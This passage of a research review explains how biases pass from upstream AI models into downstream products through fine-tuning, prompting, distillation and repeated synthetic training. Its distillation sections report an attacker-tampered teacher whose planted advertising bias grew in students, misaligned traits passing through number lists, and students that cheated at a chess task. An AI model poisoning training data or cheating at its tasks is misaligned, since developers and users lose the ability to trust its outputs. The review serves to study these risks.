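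Steed and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much the upstream model and the fine-tuning data each contributed to bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's success rate on those biographies was 6.5% higher relative to "he" biographies. A large change in upstream bias went with a change of only 0.5%. The upstream model mattered more for the toxicity task, where an increase of one standard deviation in its negative associations with a group went with 3.7% more false alarms about that group. A 10% increase in the group's share of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data went with 6.3% more false alarms.

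The same paper also contains good evidence that biases do transfer. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" or "Jewish" from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93), while a model without pretraining lost it (0.09). Steed and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model had learned from pejorative uses of these words on the web. But leaving just a few mentions in the fine-tuning data was enough to give a model without pretraining the same bias.

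Their results also show that fixing the fine-tuning data can be difficult. Although the data explain most of the bias, balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the pretrained model's biases, probably because the wording of the biographies still differed.

### Planting a bias upstream

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, began with a mathematical reason to expect transfer. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results. Each step of training changes the weights w in proportion to

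(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where y is the correct label and σ converts the classifier's score into a probability. The expression in brackets is the error on that example. If a feature is zero in every example, the error gets multiplied by zero and the weight on that feature never changes. More generally, fine-tuning can change the classifier only in directions that the new examples cover, and it leaves a bias in any other direction exactly as it was.

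Modern networks aren't linear, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a classifier on the result and adapted it to other tasks, such as recognising cars or food. None of the new training images had yellow squares. They measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified image made the adapted model misclassify it. Because a square can cause errors in any model, they compared the results with those for classifiers whose original training images had no squares.

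The planted bias appeared across the new tasks. It was strongest when the researchers froze the network and trained only a new final layer. When they retrained the whole network, the bias was weaker but still present. In several other network designs, full retraining left less of the bias. The researchers were surprised that the amount of transfer had no clear relation to the number of dog photographs with squares.

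Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding yellow squares evenly across all the categories in the new training images. This worked when they retrained the whole network, but some of the bias remained when they retrained only the final layer.

The researchers found similar results when they replaced the artificial yellow-square bias with a social one. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs of celebrities in which 80% of the men were old and 80% of the women were young. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of women only, half of them old and half young. The model still tended to classify men as old, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when only the final layer could change.

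The last experiment by Salman and colleagues tested a bias that a model had picked up from ImageNet, rather than one they had planted. Models trained on ImageNet associate a mesh pattern with the category for chain-link fences. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures sorted into ten categories, none of them fences. When they laid a mesh pattern over the test pictures, the model's answers shifted heavily towards one category. The answers of a model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not shift this way. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even a fairly large dataset can leave a bias in place if it contains nothing relevant to that bias.

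### Why the early results seem to disagree

These findings can be reconciled because the two papers mostly studied different kinds of bias. Salman and colleagues mostly studied biases that the fine-tuning data contained no information about. Steed and colleagues mostly studied stereotypes that are common on the web and therefore appear in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Removing such a stereotype upstream achieves little because the model learns it again during fine-tuning. When Steed and colleagues deleted the relevant comments from the fine-tuning data, the upstream bias survived, as Salman and colleagues would predict.

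The two papers also measured different things. Salman and colleagues tested whether any of an upstream bias survives adaptation, and found that it often does. Steed and colleagues measured how much of the downstream bias comes from upstream, which was little in the tasks they studied.

Jin and colleagues, however, succeeded in removing bias upstream. They did so by training the model on a related task, whereas Steed and colleagues edited its representations of individual words. Jin and colleagues found that their training reduced both the weight the model gave to group names and the pressure on that weight to change at the start of the next round of training. Removing gender from word representations might not have the same effects, since later layers can infer gender from other words. Steed and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible, because in both cases a later round of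 training partly overwrote what the model had learned earlier.

Measurement is also a problem. Steed and colleagues measured upstream bias by the pronouns that RoBERTa predicts before the name of an occupation, and downstream bias by how well it classified biographies. A weak relationship between the two might mean that bias doesn't transfer, or that the two measures capture different things. Delobelle and colleagues argued in 2022 that incompatible measures explain much of the conflict in this literature.

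### Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions

The early language experiments fine-tuned small models for a single narrow task. Chatbot developers instead fine-tune a pretrained model on a broad collection of instructions and good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where the biases of such models come from. They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement mostly unrelated to social groups. For example, a model shows anchoring if it recommends a larger budget than it otherwise would after a question that mentions 74%.

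They swapped the instruction data between two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and tested the models for 32 biases. If the instruction data cause the biases, models trained on the same instructions should have similar biases, and if pretraining causes them, models with the same pretrained base should.

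The models grouped mainly by pretrained model. The silhouette score, a measure of grouping, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. A more detailed comparison, using individual test scenarios, gave 0.066 for the pretrained model and 0.034 for the instruction data. The instruction data therefore also had some effect, and all the scores are low enough that the groups must overlap considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

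Swapping the data also tended to leave the direction of a bias unchanged. On a test of whether a believable conclusion makes a model more likely to accept an argument, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models still scored above zero.

This is not quite bias transfer, however, because the two pretrained models had almost no visible bias to pass on. They scored 0.04 and −0.03 on that test before any instruction tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. If so, a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have found little bias, even though products built on it would have tended to be biased in the same direction. The experiment also can't show which aspect of pretraining matters, since OLMo and T5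 differ in design and size as well as data.

The result conflicts less with Steed and colleagues' findings than it seems to. The biographies they used contained the same stereotypes they were measuring, whereas a general collection of instructions probably contains little that would teach a model to anchor on numbers or to stop doing so. Pretraining would then have more influence on the model's behavior.

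### Combining an image model with a language model

Upstream bias seems to matter much less in one common design for systems that answer questions about pictures. These systems often process the picture with a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and pass the result to a language model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models that were similar in accuracy but differed in bias and connected each to the same language model, Phi-3. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, using the same data each time.

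They then compared the biases of the ten CLIP models with those of the ten finished systems, using measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnicity bias. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and most were weak. For example, CLIP models that performed better on lighter-skinned people did not reliably lead to systems that did the same. With only ten models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

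Ramos and colleagues think that the systems lost their differences because training adapted them all to the same language model. They measured how similarly pairs of models represented the same images, on a scale where 1 means identically. The average rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. If this explanation is right, ten companies that share a language model and training data could end up with similar biases even if each chose a different CLIP model.

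They also found that the bias of a CLIP model depends heavily on the pictures used to test it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole collection had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. A single upstream bias score may therefore be a poor guide to the bias of any particular product, even one that keeps all of the upstream model's biases.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

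Many companies adapt a model by writing instructions for it, perhaps with a few examples, without changing its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Bias after Prompting*, using four open models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The nurse thanked the electrician because she was kind", and the model had to choose whom the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

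They applied this measure first to the model's raw predictions of the next words and then to its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Using the same measure for both makes the results directly comparable. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model. It stayed above 0.90 when they varied the number and content of the examples in the prompt, including examples that defied stereotypes. In a separate test of other kinds of bias, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. They also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently.

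The size of a bias can change a lot even when correlations are this high. The average bias of the smaller Llama 3 model was 37% in its raw predictions, 28% with a simple prompt and 26% with examples. With the simple prompt, its bias fell from 28% to 7% on sentences whose grammar leaves only one correct answer, but went from 46% to 49% on ambiguous sentences. The larger Llama 3 model improved on both kinds of sentence, and its average bias fell from 22% to 10%.

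The pattern of bias persisted, as expected, because prompting does not change a model's weights. Sivakumar and colleagues had no version of each model with less bias to compare it with, and they say explicitly that they make no causal claim. Their study is still an important addition, because earlier papers that found little transfer had studied fine-tuning. It would be a mistake to apply those reassuring results to a company that only writes a prompt.

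### What happens when the upstream model is fair

An upstream developer may instead deliberately make a model fair. Hopkins and colleagues prove that a downstream developer can undo this through fine-tuning, but that this makes other aims harder to achieve. The downstream developer may have good reasons for undoing it. For example, a model whose predictions ignore sex might be a bad basis for a medical tool, because the risk of many diseases depends on sex.

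Suppose the upstream model turns an input into a set of features and makes its prediction by adding them up with weights w. The downstream developer keeps the features and learns new weights, r. Three quantities then describe how fair the models are:

- ε_p is the most that the upstream model's average prediction changes per unit of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, among people who are alike in other specified respects.
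- ε_v is the same quantity for the downstream model. Undoing the upstream constraint means making ε_v much larger than ε_p.
- η_v is the equivalent limit for a second attribute, such as age, that the downstream developer wants the predictions to ignore.

The theorem states that

(ε_v / ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆,

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights. The left side says that undoing the constraint takes large weights. Upstream training has produced features that respond only weakly to sex, and the downstream model has to magnify that response. The right side says that the developer's own fairness target requires small weights, because large ones also magnify the response to age.

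Suppose C₅ is 1, C₆ is 100 and ε_p is 0.01. A developer who wants ε_v to be 0.2 needs weights of size 20 or more. But if the developer also wants η_v to be 0.1, the weights can't exceed 10, so the tool must either make less use of sex or depend more on age.

The theorem is less strict than this example suggests, because C₅ and C₆ aren't constants and depend on the direction of the weights as well as on the features. A developer may therefore be able to ease the conflict by choosing a different combination of features. The upstream model may also have become fair only because features that respond strongly to sex cancel out under the original weights. In that case C₅ is close to zero, and new weights can easily bring the bias back. The proof shows why there may be a conflict but does not establish how severe it will be in practice.

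Hopkins and colleagues looked for the conflict in more than 10,000 image classifiers. The task was to tell land birds from water birds without being influenced by the background, which served as the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained upstream models with fairness constraints of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned the final layer with separate fairness constraints. Some of the fine-tuned models undid the upstream constraint, whatever it was. But the stronger the upstream constraint, the more accuracy downstream developers had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream constraint affected this trade-off more than the downstream one did.

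Developers who retrain the whole network might be less affected by an upstream model's bias, since Salman and colleagues found that full retraining could remove a bias that remained when layers were frozen.

### Errors in explanations along a chain

A company that suspects an upstream bias might ask its suppliers to explain their models' decisions. Hopkins and colleagues prove that such explanations can become much less reliable as the chain of suppliers gets longer. In their setting, an explanation lists how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. A supplier estimates these numbers by testing its model on slightly altered inputs, so they contain some error. The next company multiplies them by the equivalent numbers for its own model, following the chain rule of calculus, and passes on the result.

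For a chain of d models, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) × (the expected squared error of the first explanation) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

C₃ is larger if the models respond strongly to their inputs or if each company's estimates are noisy. If C₃ is 2 and there are five models, the original error can grow sixteenfold, and the other companies' estimates can add at most 15 times C₄ in further error. The growth is exponential only if C₃ is above 1. If C₃ is 0.5, the original error shrinks at each step and the added errors never total more than twice C₄. These figures are upper limits, although Hopkins and colleagues give an example that reaches the limit.

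In simulations with small networks, the gap between these combined explanations and ones computed from direct access to the whole chain grew as the chain became longer and as more models fed into each step. People who followed a combined explanation to get a different decision typically had to change more about themselves than people who followed a direct one.

The same errors could mislead a company looking for bias. An employer might want to know whether its hiring software penalises applicants for something closely tied to ethnicity, such as postcode. If a text extractor and a scoring model from different suppliers come before the employer's own tool, the combined explanation could give postcode far too little importance. The employer could avoid this by testing the whole chain directly, but each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which suppliers usually charge for.

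### Conditions that favour transfer

A bias is most likely to reach a product if the upstream model's weights don't change, as when a company only writes a prompt. Ramos and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ghate and colleagues, who found that CLIP's biases carry over to new tasks when people use the model without further training.

If a company does fine-tune the model, the effect of the upstream bias depends a lot on whether the company's data contain anything relevant to it. According to Ramos and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky found in 2023 that upstream bias affects fine-tuned image models only if the new data are scarce or themselves biased. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that even a large dataset is scarce in this sense if it has few relevant examples. If the new data contain the same bias, the product will probably be biased too, and replacing the upstream model won't help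 much.

Freezing most of the network usually preserves a bias, but it is a less dependable sign that the bias will carry over. The CLIP models were frozen, but their individual biases did not carry over, perhaps because the network connected to them was trained so much. Jin and colleagues expected freezing to preserve the benefits of their upstream treatment, but in two of three comparisons freezing made the final model more biased. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task properly and relies on crude associations instead.

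Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old compared with the ones companies now rent, so it is more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting how much bias to expect. For example, one company uses records from two hospitals to fine-tune the app that summarises doctors' visits. If the upstream model has mistaken associations about diabetes, thousands of consultations about diabetes could correct them, unless another biased model wrote the example summaries, as might happen in distillation. But if the model misreads a dialect that hardly any patients at those hospitals speak, fine-tuning probably wouldn't fix that. The hospitals' own tests might not reveal the fault either, since their test records would contain just as few speakers of the dialect.

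## Experiments on training one model with another's output

The fine-tuning experiments described so far mostly used examples that people had written or collected. In distillation, a teacher model writes the examples for a student model. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the student learns to reproduce the text of the teacher's answers. In the other, it also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Developers use the term "synthetic data" for any text that a model writes for use in training, whether or not they are trying to copy that model.

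A developer usually wants a student to learn one particular thing from a teacher, such as how to summarise contracts. But training pushes the student to match everything about the teacher's answers, including their tone, choice of examples and any political slant. The teacher's word probabilities contain even more information than its answers. For example, a teacher might write "he" after "The nurse said that" in one answer while giving "she" a probability of 80%, and a student trained on the probabilities also learns that association.

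Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing training examples that show an unwanted bias may not always be enough to prevent a model from learning it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never received the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it was more likely than before to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning. They also found that malicious behaviour could pass through lists of numbers in the same way.

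*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The share of answers naming the owl rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average. With a teacher that favoured whales, the share naming the whale rose from 0.6% to 48.1%. When the numbers came from a misaligned teacher, 29.5% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were malicious, compared with none before training.

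Training on thousands of lists of numbers might change a model regardless of their source, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports such a control for a version of the effect in which training on numbers changes how a model represents images. Students of teachers with a trait shifted towards it by 5.44% on average, compared with −0.08% for students of a neutral teacher.

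Another possible explanation is that the numbers contain clues to the trait, for example because a teacher that favours cats writes more nines (cats supposedly have nine lives). Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to look for the trait in the data, but the models could not find it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*) tested the idea more directly by adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken transfer if it depends on a meaningful link between cats and numbers, but strengthen it if the link is an accident of the weights, because noise should create more such accidents. The noise made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the view that the link is accidental.

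This would also explain why Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the link between owls and certain numbers arises by chance from one model's weights, a student with different weights doesn't have that link and learns nothing about owls from the numbers.

### The idea of the proof

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any data moves a student towards that teacher. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d as it acquires the trait. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for some input. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. How far this takes it in the teacher's direction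 depends on

dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst gets no closer, whatever the input is. A list of numbers works as well as a question about owls, provided that the teacher's change affects its output on that list at all.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the argument to show why the student also improves at the teacher's task. They use a toy experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised. The teacher, a small network, learns to classify handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in that task. A student with the same starting weights then sees only random noise and learns only to match those extra outputs, yet it classifies digits substantially better than chance. Li and colleagues found that this worked only if the two networks started with the same weights.

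The proof shows which way the student model moves but not how far, and it is strictly valid only for small changes. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change in its weights, whereas in many of the experiments the teacher was following an instruction. If the two models' starting weights differ, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait and the argument fails, but this doesn't rule out transfer between such models.

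### Whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA

Most researchers who study subliminal learning in open models save money by using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The matrices A and B are narrow, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can take. The constant α controls the size of the correction. Training all the weights instead is called full fine-tuning.

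Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students at many LoRA ranks, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists of numbers per run. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weaker again at high ranks. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. None of the preferences transferred under full fine-tuning.

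Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended heavily on context. Qwen has a default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes each conversation) that tells the model its name and maker. When this prompt was present in both training and testing, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. When the prompt was left out of testing, the student's share was 12.9%. Most of the effect remained when the correction was active only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the LoRA settings and the context.

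Five months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) rejected the first half of this conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all ranks. Low ranks need larger steps, so the low-rank students had barely learned anything. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

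Training on 500,000 different lists closed the gap, and the preference transferred strongly at every rank Feng and colleagues tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect. Students that went through 10,000 lists 40 times still acquired less of the preference at high ranks than students that saw 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but as the dataset grows, imitating the process that produced it becomes the simpler solution. Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting point also increased transfer, although one might expect them to reduce it.

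*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. LoRA is therefore not the cause of subliminal learning, although it greatly reduces the data needed. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, so their figures show possible rather than typical transfer.

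The finding about context still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training. A company that distils a model and later rewrites its system prompt might lose most of a trait acquired this way. But it might also test the model under one prompt, find nothing, and then deploy it under another that brings the trait out. The original results are only partly open to this criticism, because the most consistent ones came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

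### How reliably the effect appears

Other replications confirm that the effect exists but disagree about its size, even for the same model. Hadley and Gultepe found that students based on Llama 3.1 8B named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. Liu and colleagues tested five animals with that model and found a clear average increase only for owls, to 17.8%. The standard deviation between runs was 22.5 points. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that instructing a teacher to have a preference led to meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The method also failed when the bias was a whole statement, "AI is superior to humans", rather than a single word.

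The evidence on transfer between different models is also mixed. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each write 40,000 lists as an owl-loving teacher. Each student then trained on the 10,000 lists from a given teacher that, by the student's own probabilities, were most strongly linked to the instruction about owls. Afterwards, the students named the owl in the following percentages of answers:

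| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Untrained Qwen and Llama models name the owl about 1% of the time, so a teacher from another family had little or no effect on them.

Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small model, that differed in starting weights, pretraining data order, or both. When teacher and student were the same version, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the versions differed in both respects, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. That is still far more than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is typically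 tiny without them.

Tang and colleagues found much more transfer between models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities include one for the word "bear", even where the text never mentions bears. When the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities in one test with two sizes of Pythia, the smaller model passed almost none of its preference to the larger one. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary imitation.

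Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. According to Feng and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues showed this in 2026 with a teacher model that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom. The teacher answered everyday questions, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to refer to its favourite. Researchers later found that the remaining text still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot. These traces have a meaning that a different model can learn from, but the practical worry remains because the filter missed them.

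### Traits more complex than a favourite animal

Animal preferences are easy to measure but have little in common with unfair treatment of people. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether more complicated traits transfer. Its most relevant experiment used a teacher that answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training only on lists of numbers from this teacher, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the prompts with a man's name or no name. Training on data that mentions neither men nor women therefore produced a systematic difference in how the students treated them.

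They also trained a teacher to count letters in text and had it answer general questions unrelated to spelling. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A control student, trained on answers to the same questions from a model without the extra training, did not improve. In another experiment, students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

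Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is. They had to adjust the training to get the strongest effects. In the French experiment, for example, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the text of the answers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 and reached at most 17.0%. The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a model from another family.

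None of these experiments measured a common social bias, such as a lower opinion of applicants with foreign names. Such a bias would usually be visible in a teacher's answers on relevant topics, so a student could learn it without any hidden signal. Subliminal learning matters most for developers who remove those answers and assume the rest are safe. The risk appears greatest when teacher and student come from the same upstream model, as when a company builds a large product from a model, then fine-tunes the same model on that product's answers to make a smaller assistant.

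### A planted bias that grew in the student

Chaudhari and colleagues studied a deliberate bias that was visible in the teacher's answers. An attacker had tampered with the teacher's training so that it recommended an invented company, Gibble, to users who had not asked for a recommendation. On the kinds of task used for distillation, the advertisement appeared in 69.2% of the teacher's answers and 73.6% of the student's. On tasks that neither model had trained on, it appeared six times as often in the student's answers as in the teacher's. Neither a teacher trained without the tampering nor its student ever produced the advertisement.

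The bias also passed between model families, as expected when the text itself contains it. With a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rate rose from 63.2% to 69.4% on the distilled tasks and from 1.6% to 46.8% on unseen ones. Subtler biases grew too. A teacher biased towards setting children's poems in the United States did so 76.0% of the time, and its student 89.0%. The rate of unprompted suggestions of meat dishes in summaries of recipe reviews rose from 46.8% to 72.4%.

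These are cases of amplification in the strict sense. The increases on the distilled tasks were often modest. Those on unseen tasks were much larger, probably because most of the student's training examples contained the bias, so it learned as a general habit what the teacher had learned to do only occasionally. A company that tested the teacher only on unfamiliar tasks would find almost nothing wrong, with a rate of 1.6%, yet its student would show the bias in nearly half of its answers to similar tasks. Ordinary quality tests would not reveal the problem either, since the biased models scored about as well as clean ones on a standard test of general knowledge.

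A bias can also stay within one task. In another version, the attacker limited the advertisement to summaries of product reviews. It appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's summaries and 76.9% of the student's, but neither model produced it on other tasks.

### Bias over several generations

Distillation usually happens once, but successive generations of models may also train on text written by earlier ones. Repeated training on such text can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses more of the rare words and ideas in the original data. Bias doesn't necessarily worsen in the same way, because it grows only if each round of training multiplies it by more than one.

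In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly across 28 occupations. The model then wrote a new set of biographies and was trained on them, repeating this for five rounds. In the seeded version of the experiment, the model received the opening of a real biography and wrote the rest. In the few-shot version, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one.

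The main measure of bias increases with the difference between how often the model recognises men's occupations and how often it recognises women's. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Round | Bias, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Bias, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
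| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With seeded text, the bias score rose by nearly half over five rounds, or about 8% per round on average. Most of the rise came in a single jump of more than four points in the fourth round, so chance may have played a part. With few-shot text, the score rose for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU, so the score may have fallen only because the model had become bad at the task for everyone.

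Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general quality visibly collapses. The first-round results support this, since the bias score rose by about three points in both versions while MMLU barely changed. Prediction of the training text, another common measure of quality, improved in every round, so a developer who watched only that measure would have seen no warning. Other measures of bias gave mixed results. One doubled over the five rounds of seeded training, from 0.51 to 1.02, but the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

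This experiment used one small model and one narrow kind of text, and each round's data entirely replaced the previous round's. A large developer would normally mix new synthetic text with a lot of older material. Gerstgrasser et al. and Kazdan et al. found in 2024 that keeping enough human data in the mixture can prevent or slow model collapse. Their results concern model quality rather than social biases, so they don't show whether human data would also stop a bias from growing.

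A simple calculation shows what to expect if it works by dilution. Take the earlier example of a model whose bias starts at 10 percentage points and grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round, and suppose now that a share h of each round's data is human text with a bias of 10 points. If the effects mix in proportion, the bias after the next round is

new bias = (1 − h) × 1.2 × old bias + h × 10.

With no human text, the bias passes 60 points after ten rounds. If half of the data is human, it levels off at 12.5 points. If only a tenth is human, it still grows by more than 8% a round, because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. The human share has to exceed one-sixth to stop the growth, and a larger multiplier would require a larger share.

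Even then, the bias settles above that of the human text, and far above it if the human share is only just large enough to stop the growth. With a share of 20%, it levels off at 50 points. The human biographies in the experiment also added bias, since training on them raised the model's score from 10.3 to 13.2 before any training on synthetic text. Every seeded biography began with a few words written by a person, but this didn't prevent the bias from growing. On the web, people also choose which model-written text to publish, and their choices could strengthen or weaken a bias.

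## Comparisons of errors and biases across models

Two products can inherit the same bias from an upstream model and still fail different individuals. To check for overlap, researchers have to test both products on the same people or questions and compare the mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a formal measure of this overlap and used it to test the component-sharing hypothesis, first for shared training data and then for shared upstream models.

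Their measure divides the observed rate of shared failure by the baseline of independence. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to f_k,

homogenization = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

Suppose three systems each misjudge 10% of people. If their errors were independent, all three would misjudge one person in a thousand. If all three actually misjudge the same five people in a thousand, the measure is 5, which is the observed rate divided by the rate expected from independent errors.

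### Shared data and shared models

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models to make different predictions about the same people. With American census records, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another whether they had health insurance, and a third how their income compared with the poverty line. The researchers compared models trained on the same sample of records with models each trained on its own sample from the same population.

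Sharing a sample generally increased homogenization across three datasets and four kinds of model. Error rates were nearly identical whether or not the models shared a sample, so a check of accuracy would have missed the difference. Both conditions used the same people and tasks, so the result cannot be due to some people being harder to predict than others. There were some exceptions, partly because few people are failed by all the models, which makes the count of such people unstable.

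In the census data, the shared failures fell on individuals more than on racial groups. A group version of the measure, which uses each group's failure rate instead of individual outcomes, stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial averages would have found almost no homogenization.

The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some classifiers were built on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and others had the same design but started from random weights. The classifiers built on CLIP had fewer failures in common than the others, though the researchers had expected more. One possible reason is that the classifiers trained from scratch learned only from the celebrity photographs and picked up the same quirks, while CLIP's much broader training made the classifiers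 built on it less dependent on those photographs.

Among the classifiers built on CLIP, those that kept it frozen were more homogeneous than those that retrained it, as the hypothesis predicts. Freezing also produced the most homogeneous results when the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights produced results no more homogeneous than full retraining did. The fraction of weights two products have in common is therefore a poor guide to how many failures they will share.

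### Wrong answers that models have in common

Buyers often don't know what components two commercial models share, but they can compare the models' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the pair chose the same wrong answer.

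| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
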